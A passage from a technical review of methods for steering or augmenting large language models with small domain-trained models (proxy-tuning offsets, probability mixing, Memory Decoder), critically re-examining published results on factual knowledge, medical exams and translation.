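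Direct tuning can damage knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 15,000 examples of instructions and responses. Its accuracy on separate factual questions fell 7.4 points from its peak during training. The fall was only 0.9 points when they updated only the attention weights, which govern how the model combines information from different parts of the text. The damage therefore depends on the training method, and an organisation that can train its model has other ways to limit it.

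A rival explanation for the TruthfulQA result is that the offset made the models more cautious. A noncommittal answer, or one that rejects the question's premise, is rarely false. When Liu and colleagues raised the offset strength from 0.2 to 2, the share of true answers kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4 and then fell. They attribute the fall to the models declining to answer more often.

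The prompts may have added to the caution. Liu and colleagues gave every chat model, including the expert, a system prompt that told it not to share false information if it didn't know the answer. The small base model did not receive this prompt. The offset therefore contained the effects of both the instruction and the training, and raising the offset's strength amplified both. The directly tuned models received the same instruction, but without the amplification.

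Outright refusals can explain only part of the difference. At 70 billion weights, the model with the offset gave informative answers 1 point less often than the directly tuned model and true answers 6.5 points more often. But a cautious answer such as "There is no scientific evidence for this" can also count as informative. It is a good reply to many TruthfulQA questions, and a model that had learned to answer leading questions cautiously could give it with little knowledge of the subject.

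The multiple-choice results favour the explanation based on caution. The model must choose an answer in this format, and the directly tuned models did better, by 4.2 points at 13 billion weights and 9.1 points at 70 billion. If direct tuning had erased many of the relevant facts, it should have lowered these scores too. The small chat model may also have been unusually well suited to the written test. On its own, it gave answers that were both true and informative 81.3% of the time, slightly more often than either of the larger chat models, so some of the offset's advantage over direct tuning may come from the choice of expert.

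*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that the correct answer often ranks among a model's most likely tokens even when the model replies that it is unsure. An offset that encourages such replies could raise the truthfulness score while hiding facts that the large model holds. The hospital group might accept this for questions about dosage, but the offset would not make the model more knowledgeable.

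### Results on newer models

Later researchers have repeated parts of this work, mostly on exams and reasoning problems. *ProxyThinker* (2025), for example, used the offset to improve reasoning in models that handle images as well as text. No one appears to have published a repeat of the TriviaQA or TruthfulQA comparison on a large model released in 2025 or 2026.

The closest evidence on knowledge comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tried proxy-tuning on three families of models. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined Llama 3.1, from 2024, with a pair of OLMo 2 models from 2025. Llama and OLMo have different vocabularies, so the researchers converted all the models' predictions to the byte level before adding the offset.

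| Large model and expert | Large model alone | Expert alone | With offset | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B, Llama-2 7B chat | 26.6% | 40.9% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-2 2B chat | 17.7% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 75.1% |
| OLMo 7B, OLMo 1B chat | 22.5% | 31.6% | 34.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 1B chat | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% | Not tested |

In every row, the combination scored higher than either model alone. Hayase and colleagues' result is the most striking: an expert with only a billion weights, which scored 35.2% by itself, helped a larger model reach 59.5%. The expert probably did not supply most of the knowledge needed for the additional correct answers.

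The large models' low scores without the offset are weak evidence of how much they know, because the tests gave them instructions but no worked examples, and pretrained models often fail to follow instructions. Llama-2 70B scored 26.6% under those conditions, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. *Llama 2* reports 68.9% for the same model with five worked examples, which is higher than its scores here with the offset or after direct tuning.

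The offset closed about 86% of the gap for the Llama-2 family, 82% for Gemma-2 and 42% for OLMo. These percentages are rough, because Fei and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on only 200 questions per benchmark and the other models on up to 1,000. With so few questions, OLMo's 2.4-point lead over its expert could easily be due to chance.

Fei and colleagues also developed nudging, a method that involves no arithmetic on logits, and its results support the same view. The large pretrained model writes the text, and a small chat model supplies the next word whenever the probability of the large model's most likely token falls below a threshold, usually 30% or 40%. Scores rose substantially with a larger pretrained model but changed little with a larger chat model. When Llama-2 7B chat nudged Gemma-2 27B, the pair scored 67.0% on MMLU. That is 26 points more than the chat model scored alone and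 nearly 10 more than Llama-2 70B chat, so the newer pretrained model must have supplied much of the knowledge.

Llama 3, from 2024, was an exception. On many tests, adjusting the output of its 70-billion-parameter pretrained model with the 8-billion-parameter chat model gave worse results than using the small chat model alone. On arithmetic word problems, the pair scored 68.5% and the small chat model alone scored 73.3%. On MMLU, the pair scored slightly higher, 66.2% against 64.9%, but the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%.

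Fei and colleagues attribute this to the extra training that Meta gave Llama 3's chat models in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Fine-tuning of this kind teaches skills as well as behaviour, so the small model may be better at the task than a much larger model that has only been pretrained. The claim that ability comes from pretraining and behaviour from fine-tuning fit the chat models of 2023 better. Even in Llama 3, it holds better for facts than for skills, since the large pretrained model slightly raised the score on MMLU but lowered it on arithmetic.

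## The view that the offset can supply missing knowledge

The hopeful view is that an offset can pass facts from a small model to a much larger one that lacks them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama-2's 7-billion-weight chat model scored 23.0% on arithmetic word problems, against 9.6% for a pretrained model ten times its size. Domain training may likewise give a small model facts that a much larger one lacks. The best argument for this view is that in proxy-tuning, the expert and the small base model differ only because of the domain training. If adding the difference between their logits helps a large model answer questions about events after its own training ended, the improvement must come from the domain training.

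### Machine translation

An early form of the method comes from machine translation, two years before *DExperts*. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, wanted a model that had learned German-to-English translation from legal texts to translate medical ones. They assumed that they had no medical translations to train it on, only medical text in English. So they trained one language model on medical English and another on legal English, and added the difference to the translation model's score for each possible next word $y$:

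$$\log p_{\text{translation}}(y) + \beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{medical}}(y) - \log p_{\text{legal}}(y)\big]$$

This is the offset formula, with $\beta$ as the offset strength. All three models were small recurrent networks of similar width, so the experiment tested the subtraction and not the effect of a larger model. Dou and colleagues repeated it for every pairing of law, medicine and information technology (IT), and for two translation models trained on general text and then used to translate TED talks. They scored the results with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the wording matches a human translation.

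| Trained on | Tested on | Translation model alone | With in-domain model added | With difference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Medicine | 13.60 | 13.74 | 16.39 |
| Law | IT | 4.34 | 4.41 | 5.49 |
| Medicine | Law | 4.57 | 4.54 | 5.89 |
| Medicine | IT | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.51 |
| IT | Law | 4.30 | 4.29 | 5.87 |
| IT | Medicine | 8.56 | 8.15 | 10.29 |
| General, from Czech | TED talks | 24.25 | 24.29 | 26.52 |
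| General, from German | TED talks | 24.00 | 24.03 | 25.53 |

Adding the difference between the two language models' scores raised the result in all eight cases, by 1.7 points on average. Adding only the target-field model's scores gave no gain on average. A medical language model gives high scores to ordinary English words as well as medical ones, and the translation model already handles ordinary English well. Subtracting the legal model's scores cancels most of the boost to ordinary words and leaves the boost to words that doctors use more than lawyers do.

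The method assumes that the two language models differ in roughly the way a medical and a legal translation model would. Dou and colleagues checked this by training translation models for both fields and comparing the differences word by word. They found a rough correlation, but they used only 100 words that are frequent in both fields. This leaves out words that occur in only one field, which are the words a translation model is most likely to lack.

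Dou and colleagues counted word pieces that occur in the target field but never in the translation model's training data, and found that the model struggled to produce them with or without the offset. One German test sentence asks why regulators approved the drug Abilify, a name the model only had to copy from the German. The translation model alone wrote something garbled about a reminder. With the offset it wrote "why has been approved?", which has the right verb but omits the drug's name.

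A second version of the method did produce "Abilify", but it involved training the translation model itself, on data that included medical English copied onto the German side. Dou and colleagues also suspected that language models make translations more likely to omit parts of the source, because they give a high probability to fluent text whether or not it covers the source. In a related experiment, a penalty for skipping source words raised the second version's score by more than 5 points, compared with 2 for a translation model without the language models.

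Part of this failure is specific to translation. The medical language model did not receive the German sentence as input, so it could favour drug names but not Abilify specifically. In proxy-tuning, the expert receives the same prompt as the large model. The training data of a model trained on 715,000 legal sentences may also have lacked some of the pieces of the word, whereas a modern large model has been trained on many examples of nearly every piece in its vocabulary and lacks only the right sequence for a new name. Even so, the BLEU gains in 2019 seem to have come mostly from words that the translation model could already produce.

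### Recent news

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test on a large language model. They took 3,531 questions from RealTimeQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from news sites. The questions date from June 2022 to December 2023, after the reported end of GPT-3.5's training data. For each question they retrieved ten articles through Google, then continued pretraining Llama-2 7B on those articles. They call this model an "oracle" expert because it trained only on articles relevant to the test. An organisation that doesn't know its users' questions in advance would have to train on the news in general. They then used the offset to re-score the four answer letters in GPT-3.5's output.

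Training raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%, and the offset raised GPT-3.5's from 54.2% to 56.5%. GPT-3.5's gain amounts to about 80 questions, and Liu and colleagues found it statistically significant. Both small models were far weaker than GPT-3.5 and differed only in whether they had been trained on the articles, so it is hard to attribute the gain to anything else. This is the best published evidence that an offset can carry new information to a large model.

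The small model learned less than we might expect, given that it was trained on articles chosen for the questions it was tested on. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores $k + (1-k)/4$. By that estimate, training took the small model from knowing about 5% of the answers to knowing 16%. This may understate its knowledge, because small pretrained models are often bad at matching an answer to its letter. By the same estimate, GPT-3.5 went from 39% to 42%.

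Overlap with questions that GPT-3.5 already answered correctly probably explains much of the fall from 8.8 points to 2.3. GPT-3.5 got 54.2% of the questions right, so if the expert's gains were spread evenly across the questions, only about 4 points of them would fall on questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. That part of the loss doesn't count against the offset, which could not have improved answers that were already right. Under the same assumption, a further 1.7 points were lost for other reasons. A small offset is less likely to change an outdated answer when the large model is confident in it, and the offset must also have turned some right answers into wrong ones. Liu and colleagues report only the net result, so we can't separate these two effects.

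We also can't tell how many of the facts GPT-3.5 lacked. Liu and colleagues suggest that it did well unaided because some answers could be guessed or because its instruction tuning included newer material. The version they used dates from June 2023, so questions from the following months would give the clearest evidence. However, Liu and colleagues report only a single score for the whole period.

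The expert may also have learned something weaker than facts. Articles retrieved for a question probably mention the right answer more often than the three wrong ones. A small model can learn from them that a name has been in the news without learning what the person did. That familiarity would raise its score on multiple-choice questions, but it would help much less when someone asks the question without listing the options.

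Choosing a letter is also much easier than writing a new name. The question already contains the correctly spelled name, so the offset only has to make one of four letters the most likely. The Abilify sentence shows that writing a name can fail even when the name is in the prompt. Liu and colleagues could not test name writing with GPT-3.5 because of its interface, and they did not repeat the news test on a large model they could run themselves.

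### Medical exams in six languages

A medical experiment in *Apollo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the hospital group's situation. They trained a family of small models on 2.5 billion tokens of text in six languages, mostly medical books, papers, web pages, exams and conversations between doctors and patients. They suggest that a hospital could use such a model as a proxy, so that the large model does not have to train on private records. They tested this on multiple-choice exam questions, with Apollo-1.8B as the expert, Qwen-1.8B as the small base model and Qwen-7B as the large model.

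| Language | Small base model | Expert | Qwen-7B alone | Qwen-7B with offset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.91% | 45.43% | 41.70% | 39.83% | −1.87 |
| Chinese | 40.07% | 62.93% | 49.52% | 51.40% | +1.88 |
| French | 22.12% | 38.01% | 37.69% | 43.30% | +5.61 |
| Spanish | 27.43% | 42.15% | 45.05% | 46.97% | +1.92 |
| Arabic | 23.71% | 34.74% | 28.31% | 29.69% | +1.38 |
| Hindi | 8.82% | 25.62% | 24.89% | 24.89% | 0.00 |

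Wang and colleagues print the Spanish change as 1.52, but their own scores give 1.92. Their average gain contains a larger mistake. They report that the offset raised Qwen-7B from 37.86% to 40.79%, a gain of 2.93 points. But the 37.86% is an average over six languages, while the 40.79% is an average over nine tests, three of them in English and two in Chinese. Averaging both over languages gives a gain of 1.49 points, and averaging both over tests gives 0.78.

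Either figure is much smaller than the 15.6 points that the small model gained from its medical training, and much smaller than the gains from tuning larger models directly. Wang and colleagues did not tune Qwen-7B itself, but the same kind of training raised the nine-test average by 10.9 points for Yi-6B and by 6.3 points for Gemma-7B. In English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, the 1.8-billion-parameter expert alone scored higher than the combined models.

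Several of these scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In Hindi the expert scored almost 17 points more than the small base model but still no better than chance. The base model scored 8.82%, so far below chance that it must often have failed to give a valid option. The expert's training therefore seems to have taught it to pick a letter. Qwen-7B could already do that, and its score did not change. In Arabic the percentages fit a test of 1,088 questions, so the gain was 15 questions, about as large as the sampling error in either score.

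The gain is large only in French. The French percentages are consistent with a test of 321 questions, which makes the gain 18 more correct answers. Each score has a sampling error of about 2.7 points, so the improvement may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

In French and Spanish, the combination beat both the expert and Qwen-7B. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that "new accurate knowledge is generated after proxy-tuning". But a combination can beat both of its parts without any new knowledge, because two models can each come close to the right answer and miss it in different ways. The invented example below uses three of the options.

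| Option | Large model | Small base model | Expert | Offset | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 3 |
| First wrong answer | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Second wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

The large model alone chooses one wrong answer, and the expert chooses another. Both rank the right answer second, and adding the offset moves it to first. The combined model is more accurate than either part, but it uses only information that one of them already had. If Qwen-7B contributed strong evidence, as in this example, the offset mostly brought out knowledge that Qwen-7B already had.

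The training data make that explanation plausible for French. The corpus has only about 9 million tokens of French medical text, against about 1.4 billion in English. Training Qwen-1.8B on the French portion alone raised its French score from 22.12% to 23.81%, while training it on all six languages raised the score to 38.01%. So most of what helped the expert in French came from other languages, and Qwen-7B may have learned many of the same facts in pretraining without being able to use them well in French. The French and Spanish data also included practice questions from the exams used as tests. Wang and colleagues removed exam questions that shared 64 or more consecutive characters with a test item, which makes memorised answers unlikely, but the expert could still learn how the exam questions are worded.

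The English results are harder to reconcile with the view that the offset can supply missing knowledge. The expert had the most text to learn from in English, and it outscored Qwen-7B by almost 4 points, yet its offset lowered Qwen-7B's score. A gain in the small model's accuracy therefore does not guarantee any gain in the large model's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the offset strengthened second-best answers too much.

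A stronger test of the claim would take the questions that Qwen-7B answers correctly only with the offset and ask them again without it, in English or Chinese or with different worked examples. Qwen-7B already held the knowledge for any question it then answered correctly, and the expert would be the likely source for the rest. Wang and colleagues report only overall scores.

### Invented facts and private information

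The most informative experiment would be to train a small model on facts that the large model can't know, add the offset, and have the large model write out the answers. No one appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has instead used offsets to transfer visual reasoning (*ProxyThinker*) and the effects of instruction training (Hayase and colleagues).

*CoSteer* (2025) comes closest to supporting this view, because its large model lacks the relevant information. A small model on the user's device runs twice at each step, once with the user's private profile or past writing in the prompt and once without. The difference between the two sets of log-probabilities steers a large model in the cloud, which receives only the user's request and the tokens chosen so far. For a detail such as the name of the user's employer, the small model has no information that favours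 the right answer unless the profile is in its prompt. The difference therefore captures the profile's full effect, which is the best case for an offset.

*CoSteer* measures the quality of personalised writing more than the transfer of facts. On one dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4o graded how well each response suited the user. For reviews, abstracts and longer posts, the paper reports overlap with reference texts. A response can do well on these measures by matching the user's tone and favourite subjects, so the scores don't show how often the offset transferred a name or date. The small model could also copy such details from its prompt, which is easier than recalling them from training, as an expert in proxy-tuning has to do.

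Merchant and Levy used newer text to change a large model's choices. They asked the 27-billion-weight Gemma to build a portfolio with two stocks from each of several industries. In airlines, its choices reflected the older reputations of Southwest and United, whose fortunes had since reversed. They built the offset as they had for mergers, but from reports about the two companies, with 2014 to 2016 as the period to forget and 2022 to 2024 as the period to keep. The offset reduced the bias towards the older reputations. But the large model, released in 2025, had probably been trained on much of the recent news already, and a stock pick requires only a choice between well-known names. The experiment therefore shows that an offset can change which information a model relies on, but not that it can supply information the model never had.

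Researchers already have suitable facts for a better test. Zhao and colleagues took 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024 and extracted statements that Gemini 1.5, whose training data ended in November 2023, could not have known, but they used these statements only to study direct tuning. *TOFU* (Maini and Lipton, 2024) uses 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Since these authors don't exist, no model trained before *TOFU* was published can know where they were born or what they wrote, although it might guess a birthplace from a name.

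In work on offsets, researchers have so far used the invented authors only to test the removal of knowledge. A model first learns the profiles, and then the method has to make it forget some of them. For instance, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) uses these profiles to compare its own method with the one in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024). To test whether an offset can add facts, researchers could teach the profiles to the small model only and ask the large one about them. This would be an easier test than replacing an outdated drug recommendation, because neither the large model nor the small base model would already favor an answer.

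The training procedure in *Offset Unlearning* might help with the harder case. It starts with two identical small models, so the offset is initially zero, and then trains one of them. Ordinary proxy-tuning trains the expert to improve its own predictions, without using the large model. Here the training objective applies to the combined output of all three models, so the small model keeps changing until the offset is large enough to alter the large model's answer. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* objects that this approach can produce degenerate text and damage knowledge that the model should keep. This objection may apply less to adding facts, because it concerns objectives designed for forgetting. The procedure doesn't change the large model's weights, but it needs that model's logits throughout training, which rules out most commercial services.

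## The view that the small model should be mixed in as a separate source

A logit offset can fail to pass on a fact the expert has learned, either because the small base model already gave the right answer a high probability or because the large model gives another answer a much higher one. Interpolation avoids both problems by leaving out the small base model and averaging the probabilities of the expert and the large model. The average therefore draws on everything the expert has learned, not only on how it differs from the small base model.

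### What averaging guarantees

If the expert has weight $w$, a number between 0 and 1, the mixture gives a token $y$ the probability

$$p_{\text{mix}}(y) = w\,p_{\text{expert}}(y) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{large}}(y)$$

The second term can't be negative, so mixing gives the token at least $w$ times the expert's probability, however unlikely the token is under the large model, while an offset doesn't guarantee this minimum.

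*Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an encyclopaedia sentence about an actor who starred alongside Mark Strong and Derek Jacobi. The small model gave "Jacobi" a probability of 68.94%, and the large base model gave it 0.12%. At an assumed weight of one half, the mixture gives it 34.5%. The effect of an offset would also depend on the probability that the small base model gives "Jacobi", so the table below tries several invented values for that probability. The last row also lowers the large model's probability to one in a million. The calculation treats all other tokens as a single alternative.

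| Large model | Small base model | Mixture, weight one half | Offset, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.12% | 34.5% | 68.9% |
| 0.12% | 1% | 34.5% | 20.9% |
| 0.12% | 5% | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.0001% | 0.12% | 34.5% | 0.2% |

The offset does better when the small base model assigns as little probability to "Jacobi" as the large one does. Once the small base model assigns it more than about 0.5%, the mixture does better, and the mixture's result barely changes however much probability the large model assigns to another name.

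The guarantee covers a token's probability, but greedy decoding outputs only the most likely token. If the large model gave another surname 90%, that surname would get at least 45% in the mixture and beat "Jacobi". The guarantee also weakens over a name of several tokens. Suppose a drug's name has three tokens, the expert gives each 99%, and the large model gives each almost nothing. Sampling would then produce the whole name 12% of the time if the expert's weight is one half, and 71% of the time if it is 0.9.

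Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, work out when a mixture replaces the large model's preferred token. Let the expert prefer $v$ and the large model prefer $u$. Then $v$ overtakes $u$ if

$$w\,[\,p_{\text{expert}}(v) - p_{\text{expert}}(u)\,] > (1-w)\,[\,p_{\text{large}}(u) - p_{\text{large}}(v)\,]$$

Neither model's probability can exceed 1, so a fully confident expert's choice is always the mixture's top choice when the expert's weight is above one half. For example, suppose an expert with a weight of 0.6 gives a new drug 99% and the old one 1%. The new drug gets about 60% if the large model gives the old drug 99%, and 59% if it gives the old drug 99.9999%. The large model's logit margin is three times as big in the second case, and an offset would have to exceed that whole margin to put the new drug first.

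Mixing in the small model as a separate source makes outdated facts easier to replace, but the large model's confidence no longer protects against the small model's mistakes. To preserve the large model's confident answers, the user must set the small model's weight below one half, which also preserves confident answers that are outdated.

Interpolation is also easier to run. It needs two models instead of three, and when sampling, it doesn't need the large model's scores. At each step, the program can sample the next token from the expert with probability $w$ and from the large model otherwise, which gives exactly the mixture's probabilities. The large model can therefore be a closed service that returns only text, provided it can continue a partly written response and the two models share a vocabulary.

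### An early test with a 30-billion-weight model

In *CombLM*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre (2023) trained separate copies of the 1.3-billion-weight OPT, an open language model from Meta, on Amazon reviews, emails from the energy company Enron, and American court opinions. They then combined each of these experts with the unmodified 30-billion-weight OPT.

They tried seven rules for combining the probabilities. The simplest is an equal average. The other six learn a weight from about a million tokens of domain text. The weight is either a constant, or computed from how spread out each model's probabilities are, or computed from both models' full lists of probabilities. Each of these three methods has two versions, one with a single weight for all tokens and one with a separate weight for every token in the vocabulary. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) for two of the rules.

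| | Amazon reviews | Enron emails | Court opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 20.37 | 5.53 | 6.50 |
| Expert alone | 17.00 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| Equal average | 15.88 | 3.47 | 4.92 |
| One weight, set from the spread | 15.50 | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| Better model chosen at every token | 12.59 | 2.89 | 4.12 |

When the weight was set from the spread, the combination improved on the better single model by 9% for reviews, 2% for emails and 4% for court opinions. The last row is an upper bound that no real system can reach, because calculating it requires knowing the actual next token to decide which model to rely on.

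Averaging two models often helps a little even when neither has special knowledge, so Ormazabal and colleagues repeated the reviews experiment with the small model before its domain training. The best rule then lowered the large model's perplexity only from 20.37 to 20.26. The original gain therefore came from the domain training.

The large model contributed less. In all three domains the small expert was well ahead of the large model, which was 23 times its size, and for the emails an equal average of the two was worse than the expert alone. The large model's contribution also shrank as the expert trained longer. On reviews, the combination's lead over the expert fell from 12% early in training to 9% at the end.

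Combining the models helped more clearly in translation between English and German or Czech. The two models scored 53.4 and 53.6 alone on BLEURT, a learned measure of how well a translation matches a human one, and the best combination scored 56.8. An equal average scored 56.6, so the choice of combination rule hardly mattered. This shows that combining two models with different strengths can improve on either one alone, but in translation the source sentence already supplies the facts.

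Mixing in a specialist can also worsen performance outside its field. On a broad collection of text, the large model's perplexity was 6.82 and the reviews expert's was 19.78. The rule that used both full lists to set one weight had a perplexity of 9.31 when the researchers fitted it on reviews alone, but 6.85 when they added general text to the fitting data. This addition raised its perplexity on reviews only from 15.36 to 15.45.

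### Imitating a nearest-neighbour search

Ormazabal and colleagues trained their expert in the ordinary way, but Cao and colleagues trained a small model specifically to serve as a second source, building on an older method called the nearest-neighbour language model.

That method keeps a record of every position in a domain's text. Each record holds the model's internal representation of the words so far, which is a long list of numbers, together with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the program finds the stored contexts closest to the current one and lets each vote for the token that followed it:

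$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y) \propto \sum_{i\,:\,v_i = y} e^{-d_i/\tau}$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to the stored context $i$, $v_i$ is the token that followed it, and $\tau$ sets how quickly a vote's weight falls with distance. The program then averages these probabilities with the language model's own. A single close match can give a rare name a high probability, so the method suits facts that appear only once or twice. But the records for 100 million tokens of Wikipedia take nearly 500 gigabytes even with a very small model, and searching them at every step is slow.

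Cao and colleagues run the search once, before training, and teach a small model to reproduce its results. I.e. for each position in the domain text they store the search's probabilities, leaving out the position's own record so that the search can't simply return the answer. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{kNN}} \,\|\, p_{\text{memory}}) + (1-\beta)\,[-\log p_{\text{memory}}(y)]$$

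The first term penalises the small model for departing from the probabilities from the search, and the second is ordinary next-token training on the actual token $y$. Cao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. *MLP Memory* (2025) uses the same kind of target for a network that takes the large model's internal state as input. Cao and colleagues' memory is instead a complete small language model that takes the text itself as input, so it can work with any large model that shares its vocabulary.

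They trained a separate memory of half a billion weights for each of three domains: clinical notes from more than 46,000 patients, financial news from April to October 2024, and Canadian decisions on refugee status. They tested each memory with 11 Qwen models of up to 72 billion weights. Perplexity for three of these models was as follows.

| Large model | Biomedicine | Finance | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
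| Qwen2.5 0.5B, alone | 17.01 | 16.04 | 9.86 | 14.30 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, with memory | 3.74 | 3.87 | 4.57 | 4.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, alone | 8.19 | 8.61 | 5.94 | 7.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with memory | 3.57 | 3.42 | 4.01 | 3.67 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, alone | 5.90 | 6.80 | 4.84 | 5.85 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, with memory | 3.44 | 3.23 | 3.70 | 3.46 |

The researchers also tuned the 7-billion-weight large model with LoRA, a form of direct tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. The tuned model averaged 4.38, worse than the memory's 3.67, though it did slightly better on law. The memories also worked with Llama models, which have a different vocabulary, after the researchers replaced the memories' input and output layers and trained them for another tenth of the original training budget.

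The memory takes little compute to run, but training it took as much as training a 7-billion-weight model for one pass through the domain text. The hospital group could spread the cost by using the same memory with several large models, but if it can't afford to train a model of that size, it may not be able to afford the memory either.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the memory's nearest-neighbour training targets mattered by replacing it with an ordinary domain-trained model of the same size. Across four sizes of GPT-2, mixing in the ordinary model lowered average perplexity from 18.34 to 13.91, while mixing in the memory lowered it to 12.01. Ordinary domain training therefore accounted for about 70% of the improvement. The remaining 30% may overstate the benefit of the nearest-neighbour targets. With the smallest GPT-2, the mixture containing the ordinary model scored 15.95, but tuning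 that GPT-2 directly on the domain gave 14.76. If that tuned model was also the ordinary model in the mixture, it would have scored better with all the weight, so the comparison put it at a disadvantage.

Cao and colleagues also used nine tests of sentiment, topic and logical implication to check whether the memory harmed general abilities. The base model averaged 67.45%, the model with the memory 69.79% and a directly tuned model 60.84%. They attribute much of the directly tuned model's drop to their scoring method, which divides by how likely each label is in the domain, rather than to severe forgetting. With ordinary scoring, its two worst falls shrink from more than 25 points each to less than 4.

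The memory's gain is fragile as well. Most of it comes from one test, where accuracy rose from 41.07% to 57.14%. Those percentages fit a test of 56 questions, so the improvement would be nine answers. On the other eight tests, the average gain was 0.6 points. Cao and colleagues also chose the memory's weight separately for each test, going as low as 0.05, so they could nearly switch the memory off where it didn't help. A user can do the same, which is an advantage over changing the large model's parameters. However, none of the nine tests measures knowledge of the domain.

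Running the memory beside a 1.5-billion-weight model took 28% longer than running that model alone, while the full nearest-neighbour search took 117% longer. Han and colleagues found that a memory of about the same size slowed a 7-billion-weight model more, adding 63.5% to its running time. The memory has relatively few weights, but every token must pass through its 28 layers.

### What low perplexity leaves out

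A memory can lower perplexity by learning a domain's set phrases and none of its facts. The figures for large models suggest something like this happened. Going from 0.5 to 72 billion weights cuts average perplexity from 14.30 to 5.85 without the memory, but only from 4.06 to 3.46 with it. The memory therefore removes roughly four-fifths of the larger model's advantage in log-probability per token. This means that much of the text the 72-billion-weight model predicted better was text a small specialist could also predict. Cao and colleagues don't report the memory's perplexity on its own, so we can't tell how much the large model added.

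"Jacobi" is also weak evidence of missing knowledge, since many models could supply the surname that follows "Mark Strong and Derek". The financial news was a better test, because Qwen2 came out in June 2024 and its training data can't have included the news from later that year. The memory lowered the 72-billion-weight Qwen2's perplexity on financial text from 6.62 to 3.20, but the researchers didn't ask the model any questions about those events.

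### Later tests with factual questions

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), a team with many of the same members, did test factual answers in *Memory Decoder at Scale*. They trained general memories of up to 6.9 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of varied text and combined them with Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same collection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the memory's weight in each mixture.

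| Test | Pythia 2.8B alone | With 2.8B memory | Weight | Pythia 6.9B alone | With 6.9B memory | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8.30 | 17.11 | 1.00 | 22.21 | 25.58 | 0.80 |
| Natural Questions | 3.82 | 5.15 | 1.00 | 4.68 | 6.32 | 1.00 |
| PopQA | 11.45 | 12.83 | 0.85 | 14.00 | 15.13 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8.83 | 9.49 | 0.30 | 8.97 | 11.78 | 1.00 |

Every score rose, but at a mixing weight of 1 the output comes from the memory without Pythia. The biggest gain in the table, on TriviaQA at 2.8 billion parameters, used that weight, so it compares two ways of training a model of that size and provides little evidence about combining two models. The memories also started from Pythia's weights and were trained on another 300 billion tokens, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement.

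Wei and colleagues emphasise that a 410-million-weight Pythia with the largest memory averaged 37.34 over 17 tests, slightly ahead of the 12-billion-weight Pythia's 37.24. But in that pair the memory is 17 times the size of the model it assists, whereas the hospital group has a small model assisting a large one.

Their domain tests are closer to it. They attached memories of 1.7 billion weights to Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion. In law, scores with the memory rose steadily as the large model grew, from 26.53 to 44.42, so the large model was contributing. In biology, the memory raised the 14-billion-weight model from 4.01 to 21.97, but the smallest model reached 19.94 with the same memory. The researchers had trained the biology memory on the benchmark's own training data, so it would have learned the expected labels and answer formats as well as any biology.

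They also repeated the comparison with an ordinary domain-trained model, this time scoring answers. With the 8-billion-weight Qwen3, the ordinary model raised the law score from 32.67 to 37.98 and the memory raised it to 41.91. The biology score rose from 4.82 to 11.31 with the ordinary model and to 20.02 with the memory. These scores are better evidence for the nearest-neighbour targets than perplexity is, although the biology gains may mostly reflect better recall of formats.

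Better recall is a risk when the training data is confidential. Given the start of a training example about an enzyme, the biology memory reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary model. On a second test, which used four-word phrases from the training text, the figures were 56.5% and 22.6%. A memory trained on clinical notes might repeat patients' details in the same way, and because of the guarantee, the mixture could repeat them too.

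Han and colleagues ran the largest independent test, with 38,627 questions from five collections. They trained a half-billion-parameter memory on Wikipedia using Cao and colleagues' method and mixed it into Mistral-7B. When they chose the best mixing weight for each collection, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. When they used one mixing weight for all the questions, the memory corrected 124 wrong answers but made 138 right ones wrong.

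This is a poor result for the method, but it doesn't settle whether a memory can supply facts that the large model lacks. The Wikipedia text dates from 2021, and Mistral-7B, released in 2023, had probably trained on much of it. So the experiment mostly tests whether a memory can strengthen facts that the large model only partly retained from training.

### Training the small model against the large one's output

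A memory trained alone may repeat what the large model already predicts well, or contradict it where it was right. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, address this with a method called Plugin, which trains the small model through the combined output. If $b$ is the large model's probability for a token and $r$ the small model's, the combination is

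$$p(y) = \frac{b(y)\,r(y)}{\sum_{y'} b(y')\,r(y')}$$

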